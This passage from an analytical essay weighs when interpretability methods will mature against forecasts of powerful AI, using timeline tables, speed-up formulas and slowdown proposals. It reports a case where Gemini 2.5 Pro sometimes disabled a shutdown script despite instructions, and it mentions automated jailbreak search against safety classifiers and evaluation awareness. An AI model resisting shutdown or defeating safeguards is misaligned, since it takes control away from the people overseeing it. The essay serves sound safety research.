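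The table compares several of these dates with Anthropic's goal of 2027 and the two ends of Amodei's range.

| Powerful AI arrives | Where the date comes from | Methods mature in 2027 | Methods mature in 2030 | Methods mature in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Anthropic's early date for automated research teams | Same year | 3 years late | 8 years late |
| 2028 | METR's trend since GPT-4 | 1 year early | 2 years late | 7 years late |
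| 2030 | METR's older, slower trend | 3 years early | Same year | 5 years late |
| 2035 | Karpathy's estimate of 2025 | 8 years early | 5 years early | Same year |

Interpretability methods could mature anywhere from eight years after the most powerful models arrive to eight years before. This gap depends equally on when the methods mature and when the models arrive, so someone who is sure that interpretability will come too late has to be fairly sure about both dates.

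Much less evidence supports the dates for interpretability. Few statements about when it will mature give a year, as Amodei's bet and Anthropic's goal do. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* expresses the belief that researchers can build the necessary tools before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, but Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

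It is also unclear what would count as success. "Most model problems" could mean most kinds of problems, most individual cases or most of the serious ones, and nobody can count the problems that every method has missed. A checkable forecast might be that, by the end of 2028, auditors will find 90 percent of the flaws another team has planted in a frontier model. The forecast would also need a time limit for the audit and a cap on false alarms.

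### Pragmatic and ambitious researchers

Researchers have to choose projects without knowing which forecast is right. Around the beginning of December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained its choice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and now works on specific safety problems, using whatever method is simplest. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, and it particularly values work that would help by then.

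Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed "far out of reach" to the team. Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away, agents involve a more complicated process to explain, and models compensate when researchers switch off a part. The team can't rule out that more time and investment would overcome these obstacles, but it no longer wants to put most of its effort into that goal.

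The team's own record contributed to the decision. Its researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their reconstruction scores. Yet in the six months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the researchers learned little about whether the autoencoders could become reliable tools for reading any activation. They learned far more once they tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

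*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation that shows how much time a simple method can save. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the system would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

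Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that some of the most useful research has only recently become possible. His example is Anthropic's work on suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which researchers couldn't have done a year earlier because models didn't yet show the behavior clearly enough. More capable models therefore leave less time to develop the methods, but they also give safety researchers realistic examples to study.

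Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim at about the same time in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than his team. He expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. A developer who fixes a model's behavior without knowing why the fix works can't tell when the fix will stop working. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they will last long enough.

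Gao also considers recent progress encouraging. Each of the 26 heads in the "Mary" circuit has 64 channels, while OpenAI's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons in total. His suggested next milestone is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. But GPT-1 dates from 2018, so reaching this milestone would still leave researchers many generations behind the frontier. Gao doesn't say when they might catch up, and he accepts that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

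One reader thought an approach should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor, even if its results look very limited today. Ten years from that exchange is late 2035, at the far end of Amodei's range. Another reader doubted that any amount of time would be enough, because a person can't hold all the detail of a modern AI system in mind. Nanda has come to a similar view of the most ambitious vision. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, describes that vision as "probably dead".

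One commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the pragmatic position, arguing that a ten-year limit steers people away from important discoveries. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within a decade. The DeepMind team concedes that it may miss breakthroughs this way and thinks some of the field should pursue them. But it believes curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its value justifies.

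This disagreement depends heavily on how likely powerful AI is to arrive late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of pragmatic work reduces the risk from powerful AI by one unit whenever the AI arrives. A year of ambitious work reduces the risk by five units, but only if the AI arrives after 2035. Ambitious work is then the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of arrival after 2035 above 20 percent. DeepMind's team argues that research with quick feedback makes faster progress even if AGI is 20 years away, so its case doesn't rest entirely on an early arrival.

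### More people and money

The most direct way to close the gap is to put more resources into interpretability. The field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin. Amodei points out that academics and independent researchers could do many parts of the work without huge amounts of computing power.

But adding people speeds up only the work that can be done in parallel. Suppose the methods need ten more years at the present pace, and half of that time goes to steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. A field ten times as large would still need five years for those steps and at least six months for the rest. Starting at the end of 2026, it would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest instead of at the end of 2036, which is still too late for the faster forecasts.

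Money can also go to the wrong work. DeepMind's team reduced its research on sparse autoencoders because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. More funding to improve their reconstruction scores in early 2024 would have raised the scores without necessarily bringing the field closer to a working tool for examining models' internals.

### AI systems doing the research

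AI systems could add far more labor to interpretability research than hiring could, but developers also use them to build stronger models. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. A simple model shows what happens when automation speeds up both interpretability research and model development.

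Let I be the number of years interpretability still needs at today's pace, and P the number of years until powerful AI at today's pace. Automation makes interpretability research a times as fast and capability research b times as fast. The methods then mature after I/a years, powerful AI arrives after P/b years, and

gap in years = I/a − P/b

A gap of one year is more serious when capabilities are advancing at twice the speed, because models improve twice as much in that time. It is therefore useful to multiply the gap by b, which gives the amount of progress models have made beyond the powerful level by the time the methods are ready:

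gap in progress = b × (I/a − P/b) = (b/a) × I − P

Measured in years of capability progress at today's pace, this gap shrinks if interpretability speeds up more than capability research, stays the same if both speed up equally, and widens if interpretability speeds up less. It disappears when a/b equals I/P.

Suppose, for example, that from the end of 2026 interpretability takes six years to mature and powerful AI takes two years to arrive. The methods would then be ready at the end of 2032, near the middle of Amodei's range, and powerful AI would arrive at the end of 2028.

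| Speed of interpretability research | Speed of capability research | Methods mature after | Powerful AI arrives after | Gap in years | Gap in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | As today | 6 years | 2 years | 4 | 4 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 3 years | 1 year | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 4 years | 8 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| As today | 2 times | 6 years | 1 year | 5 | 10 |
| 4.5 times | 1.5 times | 16 months | 16 months | 0 | 0 |

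The gap in years between the arrival of powerful models and the maturity of interpretability methods can understate how far behind interpretability is. If automation makes interpretability research 1.5 times as fast and capability research three times as fast, the methods mature two years sooner and the gap shrinks slightly. But by then, models are ten years of progress beyond the powerful level, measured at the original pace, instead of four. For the methods to be ready on time, the speedup in interpretability research has to be three times the speedup in capability research.

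Which kind of research speeds up more depends largely on how much of it AI can't accelerate. If a share h of the work takes as long as before and AI does the rest m times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

Suppose AI does its share of the work ten times as fast in both fields. Suppose also that a quarter of interpretability research can't be accelerated, because people have to check the explanations, but that only a tenth of capability research can't be. Interpretability research then speeds up 3.1-fold and capability research 5.3-fold, so the gap in progress grows from four years to about eight. If instead half of capability research has to wait for large training runs and scarce chips, and only a tenth of interpretability research can't be accelerated, capability research speeds up 1.8-fold and interpretability research 5.3-fold, and the gap almost disappears.

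Anthropic's search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, shows that automation can greatly speed up safety work. The company compared an automated system with people who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks through its bug bounty program. The test covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers that guard against biological weapons. In all 24 combinations, the system matched or beat the best human submission, and it took 24 to 48 hours instead of weeks to months.

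However, checking whether a jailbreak works is relatively easy. Automated analysts have had much more trouble establishing why a model behaves as it does. Capability researchers, meanwhile, have plenty of benchmarks to guide their own agents. This makes the unfavorable case more likely unless interpretability researchers find better ways to check explanations automatically.

Developers can also influence the outcome by deciding what their AI systems work on. A company that moved half of its automated researchers from capabilities to interpretability would raise a and lower b. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, argues that automated alignment research would help a lot, but it also stresses restraint, because developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next one is safe.

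### Slowing development to gain time

In 2025, Amodei hoped that export controls on chips to China would gain time for interpretability. He thought they could give the United States and its allies a lead of perhaps one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If China reached powerful AI at the same time, he thought any slowdown would be essentially impossible. But even a two-year lead is shorter than the gap of three to nine years between his dates for powerful AI and for mature interpretability.

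A delay helps more when automation has already sped up interpretability research. In the example above, a two-year delay closes half of the four-year gap at today's pace. If interpretability and capability research both ran twice as fast, the gap would be two years and the same delay would close it, assuming interpretability research kept its higher speed during the delay.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act as agents and were incapable of significant deception. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn far more from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s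 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wants to use the time for, along with alignment, testing and more careful operations.

His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that others could verify what the companies do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, which would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could commit to the first step on its own, but that step would make a slowdown verifiable without causing one.

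*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It rejects stopping development altogether as infeasible and undesirable. In the model above, a speed limit would hold b down. It would have to distinguish between uses of AI, because the agents that write training software for stronger models can also write interpretability software, and a limit on all automated research would lower a as well.

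Competition works against these proposals. Amodei acknowledges that a leading AI company accelerates the whole field, but argues that it can also persuade others to copy its safety practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's leading position leaves its interpretability researchers with less of the time they need.

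Governments have not supported the idea either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Anthropic has given itself until January 15, 2027 to publish a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development, or to explain why it decided not to.
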